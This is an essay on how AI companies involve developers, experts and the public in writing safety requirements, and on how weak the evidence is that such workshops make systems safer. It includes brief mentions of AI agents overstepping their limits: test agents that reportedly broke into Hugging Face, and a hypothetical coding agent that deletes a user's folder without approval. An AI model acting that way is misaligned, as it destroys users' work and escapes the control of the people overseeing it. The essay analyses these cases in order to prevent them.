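Safety engineers have made such comparisons for physical systems. In a European project, seven teams separately assessed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of uncertainties in risk analysis of chemical establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams' estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed widely. Ranking accidents by probability could also lead to completely different conclusions from ranking them by consequences alone. So even teams that identify the same danger may disagree about whether to guard against it.

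Other studies compare methods. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques for safety-critical software*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA and two older methods to three systems, including car brakes and train doors. They report that STPA led to a wider range of software safety requirements but took beginners longer. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to a collision-avoidance system for cars and got broadly similar results from both. The advantage of one method over another therefore seems to depend on the system and on who does the analysis.

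Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim for STPA. They write that in some comparisons, the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. This is a better test than counting hazards, because it checks the analysis against a real accident. But Leveson developed the method, so comparisons by people with no stake in it would be more convincing.

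An experiment also found that people who work separately can make the same mistakes. In *An experimental evaluation of the assumption of independence in multiversion programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program from the same specification, then ran all the programs on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. The students were writing code rather than looking for hazards, but two hazard teams with the same training and the same description could well overlook the same thing.

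A company can run a test like the one Leveson and Thomas describe by keeping its old hazard lists and comparing them with later incidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Companies that had already listed the hazards of testing agents can check whether they included anything similar.

In hindsight, it is easy to misjudge whether a list of dangers anticipated an incident. "An agent may misuse its tools" fits almost any incident, and so would at least one of the 5,138 candidate requirements that Hong and colleagues generated for an assistant that handles medical records. A fair comparison needs a list whose date and wording nobody can change afterwards. Someone who did not write the list should then judge whether an entry was specific enough for a team to build a safeguard from it.

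## Who decides which requirements survive?

A danger listed in a workshop may never become a requirement, because someone has to choose which entries the company will act on. At the coding-agent company, that person might be the product manager who pays for the work. The four developers whose remarks started the process may have no say in her choice and may never learn what it was.

### Being consulted and deciding

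Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, distinguish four degrees of involvement. Organisers consult people by collecting their preferences, for example in a survey, and include them by letting them discuss options that somebody else has drawn up. In a collaboration, participants help create the options. Participants own a project when they also shape the procedure and decide the outcome.

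The degree of participation can vary within one project, so Delgado and colleagues also ask why the organisers want it, what is open to change, who takes part and in what form. For example, Chloe and Dan could collaborate on every word of the agent's approval prompts, while the company never lets them question whether the agent should send emails.

Delgado and colleagues applied this framework to 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI. Most of the projects consulted participants. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example by suggesting which features of the data it should use. Eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 projects, and only 18 projects met the same people more than once.

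No project in the sample let participants rule out AI as a solution. The way the researchers chose the sample partly explains this, since a project that dropped AI would probably not have produced a paper on AI design. The sample also leaves out teams that did not describe their work as participatory, which presumably involve people even less.

Delgado and colleagues don't argue that every project should hand over ownership, and there is a good reason not to do so for safety requirements. If the four developers had the final vote, they might remove the approval prompts because they find them annoying, even though the customer who receives the wrong email would have no vote.

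### The charge that participation lends legitimacy

A company that makes every decision itself can still say it wrote its rules "with" experts or users. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this kind of practice "participation-washing". In one of their examples, from town planning, a city requires a participation workshop before it approves a building project, and the planners may hold the workshop, get the permit and ignore what residents said.

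Birhane and colleagues cite an older precedent from the 1920s, when British colonial administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs, whose authority made foreign rule look like self-government. They also argue that activities organized by private companies cannot substitute for democratic politics. On this view, a workshop can help a company decide how its agent should treat deleted files, but it can't settle what the law should require of all such agents.

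Some practitioners reply that a little participation is better than none. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often means two hours of someone's time, and that getting 80% closer to a goal is still a win. Delgado and colleagues agree only in part, pointing out that a session can do harm if it exploits participants, strengthens people who already dominate the group or replaces a more serious process. For example, a company might cite its workshop as a reason to refuse an outside audit.

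For safety work, a better reply is that what developers know doesn't depend on how much power they have. Ben's folder was gone whether or not he has a vote, and a company that hears about it can prevent the next loss. Birhane and colleagues criticize much participation, but they also argue that projects fail when they leave out what the people affected know. Still, this reply only justifies the company in saying that it asked developers about dangers and used some of their answers, not that the developers approved the result.

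Participants have more influence when they can withhold something the organiser needs. Birhane and colleagues describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The community then refused to share the recordings with companies and set its own conditions for their use. An employee in a safety workshop can seldom withhold anything comparable, except perhaps their willingness to speak openly.

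### What staff at AI companies reported in 2022

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with nine practitioners from AI companies and three outside specialists, held between September 2022 and January 2023. The practitioners generally approved of public participation but could describe few projects of their own. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, usually experts in a field rather than members of the public. The researchers had mostly approached people with a known interest in the subject, so they took the shortage of examples as a sign that companies probably made little use of such methods.

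Money and time were the most obvious obstacles. Responsibility was scattered, so one team might not know what another had tried. The work also earned little recognition. One interviewee feared that publishing the details of a method would give away intellectual property. Staff working on general-purpose models struggled to give participants anything specific to discuss, whereas product teams could ask about a particular use.

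One interviewee recalled being told, on a well-funded project, to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. This is a single recollection, but someone who read only the final report of such a project could not have detected the interference.

Groves and colleagues used a ladder of participation, published in 1969 by Sherry Arnstein, a writer on town planning, to sort the methods that interviewees mentioned. They put co-design and workshops under "degrees of tokenism" and participatory design under "degrees of citizen power". This sorting fits the history of the terms, but it doesn't show who made the decisions in any particular project.

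*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found that practitioners had begun to work with data annotators, users and domain experts, though often with friction and with uneven support from their organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked the public how their models should behave, but the companies' staff or partners still decided what to do with the answers.

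### When the people who must obey help write the rule

Developers differ from most other participants because each requirement adds to their work. Suppose the coding-agent company proposes that the agent must not take an irreversible action without approval. An engineer suggests replacing "irreversible action" with "delete command". Her version is clearer and takes a day to build, but it doesn't cover sending emails or the other ways the agent can delete files.

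She may want to avoid the extra work, or she may correctly believe that the team can't reliably detect the other cases. Marking which scenarios from the hazard analysis each version covers is more useful than asking about her motives. If the narrower version leaves out four of ten scenarios, the company can decide openly whether to accept the risk from those four, look for another safeguard or remove the agent's access to email.

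Leaving engineers out also causes problems. A safety specialist working alone might require approval for every command, which covers all ten scenarios in theory but gives Chloe even more prompts to ignore. The specialist might also set a requirement that is impossible to meet, and the engineers may quietly ignore it and take the next one less seriously.

### Europe's code for general-purpose AI

The European Union faced this conflict on a much larger scale when it prepared its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that describes how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable or widely used models, which could cause large-scale harm. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates that the chapter applies to between five and 15 companies.

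According to the European Commission's official March 2025 account of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024. They included model providers, businesses that build on their models, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Participants could comment in meetings or send written feedback on each draft.

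The model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting, officially because the code was mainly addressed to them. This gave them considerably more access than other participants. If 1,000 people had divided evenly among the four groups and a meeting had lasted two hours, each person would have had less than 30 seconds to speak. A workshop with a few companies leaves time to argue about individual measures. The AI Office tried to limit this advantage by sharing the workshop minutes with all participants, as the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* explains.

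The chairs were short of time too. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set a deadline of 28 November 2024 for comments, and the Commission published the second draft on the chairs' behalf on 19 December. In those 21 days, the chairs had to consider 354 written submissions, or about 17 a day, and write a new text. They explained in the second draft that they had therefore concentrated on clarifications, essential details and proportionality. A submission that proposed exact wording was probably easier to use in that time than one that questioned the whole approach, and large companies can afford lawyers to draft it.

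Between the second and third drafts, the chairs dropped the key performance indicators, which were meant to help show whether a company was keeping a commitment, but made the reporting commitments more precise (European Commission, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The new text had a simpler structure and 16 commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

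Dropping the indicators could have weakened the code, because an indicator serves partly as an acceptance criterion. Without it, a company has more room to claim that whatever it does is enough. But a poor indicator can also encourage a company to produce the right number without reducing any danger. Judging whether the deletions weakened the code would require checking each deleted indicator and what replaced it.

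Euronews (2025) reported in April that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had used interviews and lobby papers to argue that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament also complained that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had agreed.

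The official account confirms that providers had extra access, but it is harder to show what they achieved with it. Meta's paper came before the third draft, and some of the later changes may have suited the company. That timing doesn't prove the paper caused the changes, since academics or smaller firms may have asked for them too. The chairs credited feedback from the survey, the working groups and the provider workshops together, which doesn't show who prompted a particular deletion.

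Before the drafting began, the technology industry association CCIA (2024) said it wanted the code to provide legal certainty, fit with international approaches and become the industry's main reference for compliance. These aims are reasonable for companies that have to follow the code, and a code that nobody signed would have had little effect, but a weak code could also meet all three aims.

Formally, providers had the same role as everyone else the chairs consulted, and none of them had the final say on the text. But providers could refuse to sign the voluntary code, which would have harmed the project much more than a civil society group walking out. The chairs therefore had a reason to accommodate the companies even if nobody lobbied them. The providers' leverage was limited, because a company that doesn't follow the code must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, which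 may take more work.

*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (European Commission, 2025) reports that the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) notes that the Commission and the AI Board, on which member states are represented, later confirmed the code as an adequate voluntary tool. The case is fairly good evidence that companies subject to a rule can gain privileged access to the people who write it. The claim that a code written without those companies would have been unworkable is plausible but untested, since nobody wrote one.

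### A toolkit with two sets of aims

*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) shows how two groups that need each other can handle different aims. It describes a smaller European project in which academics in Britain and an AI company in Italy built a free website that guides product teams through their duties under the AI Act. The website is a tool for developers, not a set of safety requirements for one system, but the teams had to settle many of the same disputes.

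The company wanted the toolkit to help its staff and others comply with the law. The academics wanted it to go further, for example on disability and on redress for people harmed by a system. The two teams discussed their aims at a two-day workshop before designing anything, then met online every week. They agreed to separate what the law requires from optional material, so users can see which tasks are compulsory. This kept the academics' ideas in the toolkit but lets product managers skip them if they are short of time.

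The teams also disagreed about progress markers. The academics didn't want users to tick off ethics as finished, and the first plan had no way to mark a task as complete. The company's staff pointed out that real projects have deadlines and that an endless list would discourage people. After asking prospective users, the teams chose colours that show progress without checkmarks or percentages.

An advisory board of 12 experts, later expanded to 23, commented on the drafts. The second round produced 177 comments, which the project team sorted into those within the toolkit's scope, those it could not act on and those to keep for later. Hollanek and colleagues don't report how many comments fell into each group, so readers can't tell whether the team set aside a few minor requests or most of the difficult ones. The board's feedback clearly shaped at least one part of the toolkit, its guidance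 that deciding not to use AI must be a real option. None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed had offered participants that option.

About a year into the project, a global consultancy bought the Italian company and had to decide whether a free toolkit still suited its business. It kept the public version free and planned to pay for upkeep by selling customised copies to clients. Hollanek and colleagues acknowledge that the project could have suffered if its aims had not matched the buyer's, and they advise future partners to discuss such changes before signing an agreement.

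The toolkit's licence allows any company to edit its copy and remove sections, so a company could delete a section on redress even if an academic had argued successfully for including it. The teams tested whether prospective users found the toolkit clear and practical, but had not yet tested it on real projects, so nobody knows how often companies delete sections.

### Following a proposal to its fate

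The study of OpenAI's mental health workshops does not show which of the experts' rules, if any, the company used. A public record of proposals and decisions would provide that kind of information. Part of such a record for the coding agent might look like this.

| Proposal | Raised by | Decision | Decided by, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every email until a developer releases it | Dan | Adopted | Product manager: nobody can recall an email |
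| Keep deleted files for 30 days | An engineer, after hearing about Ben's folder | Changed to 14 days | Head of engineering: storage costs; review after three months |
| Ask a folder's owner before deleting it | Ben | Postponed | Head of engineering: most folders have no recorded owner |

The second row would let Ben object that his team sometimes returns to test results after three weeks. He couldn't do this if the company reported only that it "took participants' views into account". The record also names someone who has to answer him. In the public version, the company could replace names with roles and leave out details that would help an attacker.

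A simple count of adopted proposals could mislead. A company that adopts 45 of 50 can advertise a 90% adoption rate, even if the 45 are changes of wording and the other five are the only ones that would have cost money. The record should therefore include the severity of the danger behind each proposal. The company should also publish its pre-workshop draft, or it could claim credit for adopting things it had already planned. Anyone can compare the successive drafts of the EU code, but they would also need the submissions to trace where a change came from.

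An independent facilitator can make it harder for management to send a team back for a different answer, particularly if participants see the summary first and can add objections. But facilitators have interests too. Euronews (2025) reported in June on a complaint to the EU's ombudsman, which alleged that consultancies that worked on the Code of Practice had commercial interests in the matter. The coding-agent company's facilitator may also hope for another contract. Publishing who paid her and who could change her report would help readers judge how independent she was.

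An adopted proposal also needs a budget. If the head of engineering agrees to the 14-day store but assigns nobody to build it, Ben's team is no better protected than before. The record should therefore name the person responsible and give a date, and someone should later add whether the store is running in the product.

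## Has this way of working been shown to make AI systems safer?

Once the coding-agent company has built its store for deleted files, it can check whether developers lose less work than before. Researchers rarely make this kind of check. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of how companies work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI. They counted 106 studies that used interviews, 28 that used surveys and 26 that used workshops. The workshop studies had 12 participants on average. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment, in which researchers compare people who use a method with similar people who don't. With so few comparisons, the review can't show whether workshops make AI systems safer.

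The review's search ended in August 2025, so any later trials are missing. Most of the studies examined predictive or other traditional machine learning, and Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether the findings apply to companies that build generative AI. The review also covers only studies with industry practitioners, which probably excludes Huang and colleagues' comparison of two models trained on different constitutions. Tests that companies ran on their own workshops but didn't publish would also be missing.

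In 19 of the 161 studies, researchers proposed a tool, template or guideline for a particular kind of product, industry or stage of development, and they co-designed many of these with practitioners. One, an impact assessment template designed with AI developers and compliance specialists, earned praise for matching the EU's AI Act and fitting into existing work. But a team could fill in the template and still release a dangerous product. Deng and colleagues call for field tests, partly because researchers often evaluate such tools in isolation from the constraints of real development.

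In recent studies, Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without an AI assistant, and Feng and colleagues compared two drafting tools, but both mainly measured what participants wrote. Hong and colleagues measured how AI agents behaved, but they did not use a workshop to write the rules. Their results support writing precise requirements without showing whether a workshop would have produced better or worse ones.

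### Five kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence that a co-design project can offer about safety, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the coding-agent company might report |
|---|---|
| Participants' approval | Eleven of 12 developers found the workshop worthwhile |
| Usability | Engineers who missed the workshop can find the right requirement and apply it |
| Quality of the requirement | Outside specialists judge it clear, testable and complete |
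| Behaviour in tests | The agent takes no irreversible action without approval in 300 test tasks |
| Incidents in use | Developers lose less work per 1,000 sessions than similar developers whose agent was built without a workshop |

People can approve of something they can't use properly. Deng and colleagues cite several interview studies in which practitioners wanted to use fairness toolkits but did not understand how the measures in them differed.

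A tool that is easy to use can still lead people to a wrong conclusion. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. A requirement can have the same defect. For example, "The agent must ask before every delete command" is easy to find and apply, but it does not cover emails.

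Even if specialists are right that a requirement is good, the product may not meet it. For example, Huang and colleagues' first models might apologise when a user greeted them, which nobody could have predicted from reading the constitution.

Tests would have caught this fault, but people in a test may not behave like users. A tester who knows the trial is about approvals will probably read every prompt, while Chloe just presses yes. Even 300 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%.

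Incidents are the strongest evidence because they include whatever the requirement, the safeguard and the tests left out. But the company can't tell from a count of incidents why the number changed. If its developers lose half as much work as before, but nobody has restored a file from the store and the agent hasn't tried to send any emails, the safeguards can hardly be the reason. The company therefore also needs a log of what each safeguard did.

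### Why a fall in incidents can mislead

Suppose a large company holds safety workshops with ten of its product teams. Users report 40 harmful incidents with these teams' products in the three months before the workshops and 20 in the three months after.

If the teams volunteered, they probably included people who already cared about safety and had time to work on it, so they might have fixed the same faults without a workshop. If the company chose the teams that most needed help, their results would tend to improve whatever it did, because a team's worst quarter is usually partly bad luck.

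The company may also have switched to a new model in the meantime. In Hong and colleagues' airline tests, an agent running on GPT-5 broke rules much less often than one on GPT-4o, although both had the same rules in the prompt. If the airline had held a workshop between the two tests, people could easily have credited the workshop with the improvement. OpenAI's reported reductions in undesired responses are similarly hard to interpret, because it retrained its model and changed the product around it at the same time.

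Comparing the ten teams with others that held no workshop can account for changes that affect everyone. If the other teams switch to the same model and their incidents fall from 40 to 24, about 16 of the 20 incidents that the workshops seemed to prevent would probably have disappeared anyway. But the comparison works only if the two groups are similar at the start, so it is better to choose at random which teams hold a workshop.

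Even with a comparison group, counts of reported incidents can mislead, because the workshops can change how many incidents people report. Suppose 100 harmful incidents occur in a quarter and people report 20% of them. After the workshops, only 60 occur, but people report half of them because the teams now know what to look for and encourage users to come forward. The count rises from 20 to 30 although harmful incidents have fallen by 40%. Reports can also fall while harm rises, if employees learn that incidents make their manager look bad. To avoid both errors, someone outside the teams should look for harm in the same way in both groups, for example by reading a random sample of sessions without knowing which team each came from.

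### Security workshops for software teams

Research on software security is a close parallel, because developers there also have to imagine dangers and then persuade someone to pay for protection. Weir, Becker and Blair (2022), in *Incorporating Software Security*, tried three short workshops with 88 developers in eight organisations. The developers began with a game in which they chose security improvements for an invented product and found out which attacks these stopped. They then asked "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" about their own product. Each group was meant to vote on which threats were most likely and most damaging, but several left this judgement to the facilitator or their most expert members. In the last workshop, the developers worked out how dealing with a threat would benefit the business, so that they could convince the product manager who sets their priorities. The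 workshops took about five hours in total and did not require a security specialist.

The researchers interviewed some of the developers beforehand and again about three months later. Two researchers then rated how far each group had adopted threat assessment and how far it made security decisions with product managers. The scale ran from 0, if nobody mentioned the activity, to 4, if the group used it in every new project. Work with product managers improved notably in four of the eight groups and somewhat in another two. Threat assessment improved notably in four or five groups (the study's results and conclusion give different counts).

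Some of the changes were concrete. One group added a security section to the template it used for handing projects over to clients. Another created gold, silver and bronze security packages for its clients to choose from.

The ratings are less convincing, partly because of how the interviews were conducted. The interviewers did not ask directly about either activity, to avoid influencing the answers, so a group that had always discussed threats could score 0 at the start because nobody mentioned it. In the later interviews, they also asked what participants had changed because of the workshops and what was better now. These questions encourage people to mention improvements, and the workshops had given participants words for what they did. Some of the apparent change may therefore be only in what people talked about.

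The transcripts were also hard to rate. When the two researchers first rated a wider set of 12 activities, their agreement was only 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. After they discussed their differences and rated everything again, agreement rose to 0.46 overall and 0.80 for the two activities in this study.

Weir and colleagues report that groups with little security expertise benefited most. This may be true, but a group that already does something in most projects has little room to rise on a scale that ends at 4. The researchers had no comparison group, and they recruited the organisations through industry contacts, university outreach and developer conferences. They held monthly follow-up sessions to identify changes with other causes, but acknowledge that they could not separate these exactly.

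More importantly for safety, the researchers had no way to check whether the groups' lists of threats were complete or accurate. They write that it would be logical to assume that involving product managers made the products' security more appropriate, but that their research provides no evidence for this. The study makes it plausible that five hours of workshops can change how some development teams work for at least a few months. An AI company could hope for the same effect, but would still have to check whether its product had improved.

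Workshops don't always achieve even that much. Weir and colleagues describe an earlier study of a large software project in which experts attacked the product to find its weaknesses, then held a workshop with 37 project members. The results were discouraging, mainly because the consultant who led the workshop pointed out problems but offered few solutions. In another project, an attempt to teach developers about their product's security problems failed because the pressure to add features left them little attention for anything else. A workshop on AI hazards could easily fail in the same way if the team leaves with a long list of hazards and no time to work on them.

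### Surgical checklists

Surgery has better evidence about outcomes, because hospitals record deaths. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, that introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Before, during and after an operation, the surgical team confirms details aloud, such as the patient's identity, any known allergies and whether all the needles and sponges are accounted for. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8% among 3,955 afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

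The researchers compared each hospital only with its own past. They also required each hospital to have a local project leader and the support of its management, so these were committed hospitals. Before the checklist arrived, the local leaders received information about weaknesses in their hospital's care, which alone could have led to improvements. However, the share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose from 34% to 57%, which makes it more plausible that better care explains at least some of the fall in deaths.

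Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined what happened when almost every hospital in the province adopted a checklist. The health ministry had ordered public reporting of how often hospitals used one. The researchers compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals before the change with 106,370 afterwards, adjusting for differences such as patients' ages and the type of operation. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

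The checklist may still have had an effect. The odds of death after its introduction were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.03. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to 20%, which would save many lives across a province, or with a slight increase. They are hard to reconcile with a reduction of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals.

Part of the difference probably comes from the patients. About 61% of the Ontario operations did not involve a hospital stay, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. Also, deaths in the earlier study fell most in hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. In richer countries, they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

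Another possible explanation is that the Ontario hospitals used the checklist less often or less carefully than they reported. They claimed to use it in 92% of operations between April and June 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Patients whose checklists were completed were much less likely to die than patients treated before the checklist was introduced, while the other patients did no better. This is weak evidence that completing the checklist saves lives, because staff may, for example, skip items in an emergency, when patients are already in more danger.

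Urbach and colleagues also suggest that earlier studies may have found such large effects because people work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and because hospitals with good results are more likely to publish. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals, chance alone would produce about five significant changes. If each hospital had written its own paper and only the successes had been published, readers would have seen six studies in favour of the checklist and none against. The same bias could affect the accounts that companies publish of their safety workshops.

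The comparison with AI has clear limits. The checklist came from international guidelines, and although the eight hospitals adapted it to their own routines, the studies did not test whether participation improved it. It also deals with known dangers in work that changes slowly, while a new model can change how an AI product behaves overnight. The difference in results between committed hospitals and a whole province does carry over. A requirement that works for the team that helped write it may achieve less when a company imposes it on 50 other teams, and a manager who sees "100% compliance" on a dashboard may not notice.

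### How large would a trial have to be?

Urbach and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no randomised trial had yet shown that a surgical checklist works, although such trials were feasible. The main difficulty in running a trial of AI workshops would be finding enough teams.

Suppose researchers draw lots to decide which product teams hold a workshop, and then compare how often the two groups' products do something harmful. They expect the workshops to reduce the share of harmful sessions from 2% to 1%. They want an 80% chance of detecting this fall if it is real, which is called 80% power, and only a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none. If all sessions were independent, each group, or arm, of the trial would need about this many sessions:

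n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The two shares of harmful sessions are p₁ and p₂. The result is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 = 2,313, or about 2,300 sessions per arm.

But sessions with the same team's product are not independent, because they share its faults. If one user's agent deletes a folder without a copy, the next user's agent is more likely to do so too. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, and multiply the required number of sessions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per team. With 100 sessions per team and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The trial then needs about 13,800 sessions per arm, or 138 teams per arm and 276 in total. The 26 workshop studies that Deng and colleagues found had only about 312 individual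 participants in total.

Collecting more sessions from each team hardly helps, because extra sessions measure the same products more precisely but don't add products to the trial. With 1,000 sessions per team, the trial would still need 118 teams per arm, and no number of sessions would bring this below about 116.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. With an average of 2%, it implies that teams' rates of harmful sessions have a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so most products would have almost no harmful sessions and a few would have many. If the products were more alike, with a correlation of 0.01, about 46 teams per arm would be enough. Researchers could estimate the correlation in a small pilot before committing to a full trial.

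Other assumptions kept the estimated sample size low. For a harm that occurs in 0.02% of sessions, detecting a fall to 0.01% would take about 235,000 sessions per arm, even if all of them were independent. Someone also has to decide which sessions were harmful. If a program makes that decision and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions, a real fall from 2% to 1% would look like a fall from about 3% to 2%. The trial would then need about 3,900 independent sessions per arm instead of 2,300.

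The choice of comparison group matters as much as the size of the trial. If the other teams carry on as before, any improvement could come from the extra hours the workshop teams spent thinking about safety rather than from working together. A fairer trial would give the other teams the same number of hours to work through requirements that specialists wrote.

### Smaller studies

A company or university could partly answer the question by studying a single product. For the coding agent, ten mixed groups could write requirements in workshops while ten groups of safety specialists wrote them alone. All the groups would have the same information and total working time. Engineers from outside the groups would then build a version of the agent to each set of requirements. Testers who didn't know which version was which would give all 20 the same tasks, including some designed to lead the agent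 to do damage.

Someone outside the groups would have to write the tasks, because tasks written by one group might favour the hazards that group had thought of. The testers should also record how much useful work each version completes, because an agent that refuses everything would pass every safety test.

This study is feasible because testers can make failures common by setting difficult tasks. A poor version might cause harm in 2% of sessions in real use but fail on 40% of difficult tasks. If failure rates differed between versions with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a study with ten versions in each group could detect an average difference of about 13 points. Adding tasks would help only a little, because the study would still compare only 20 sets of requirements. The results would not measure incidents in real use, but they could show whether a larger trial is worth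 paying for.

A company that wants all its teams to hold a workshop can choose the order at random. If 20 teams take part over a year, those still waiting serve as a comparison group. A study of 20 teams could detect only a large effect on incidents, but it might show whether the workshops affect earlier outcomes, such as how many serious hazards have a tested safeguard by release.

A company with a popular product can instead switch a safeguard on for randomly chosen users and leave it off for others. It can collect thousands of sessions quickly, and the differences between product teams no longer matter, although sessions from the same user will still resemble one another. This tests the safeguard, not the workshop where it was suggested. It is hard to justify if the harm is severe, because the company would be deliberately leaving some users unprotected.

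The company can check the store of deleted files more simply, by counting how often developers restore something and asking them whether they had another copy. If they restore 14 folders in three months and had no other copy of nine, the store probably saved those nine. Even then, some developers may have let the agent delete more freely because they knew the store was there.
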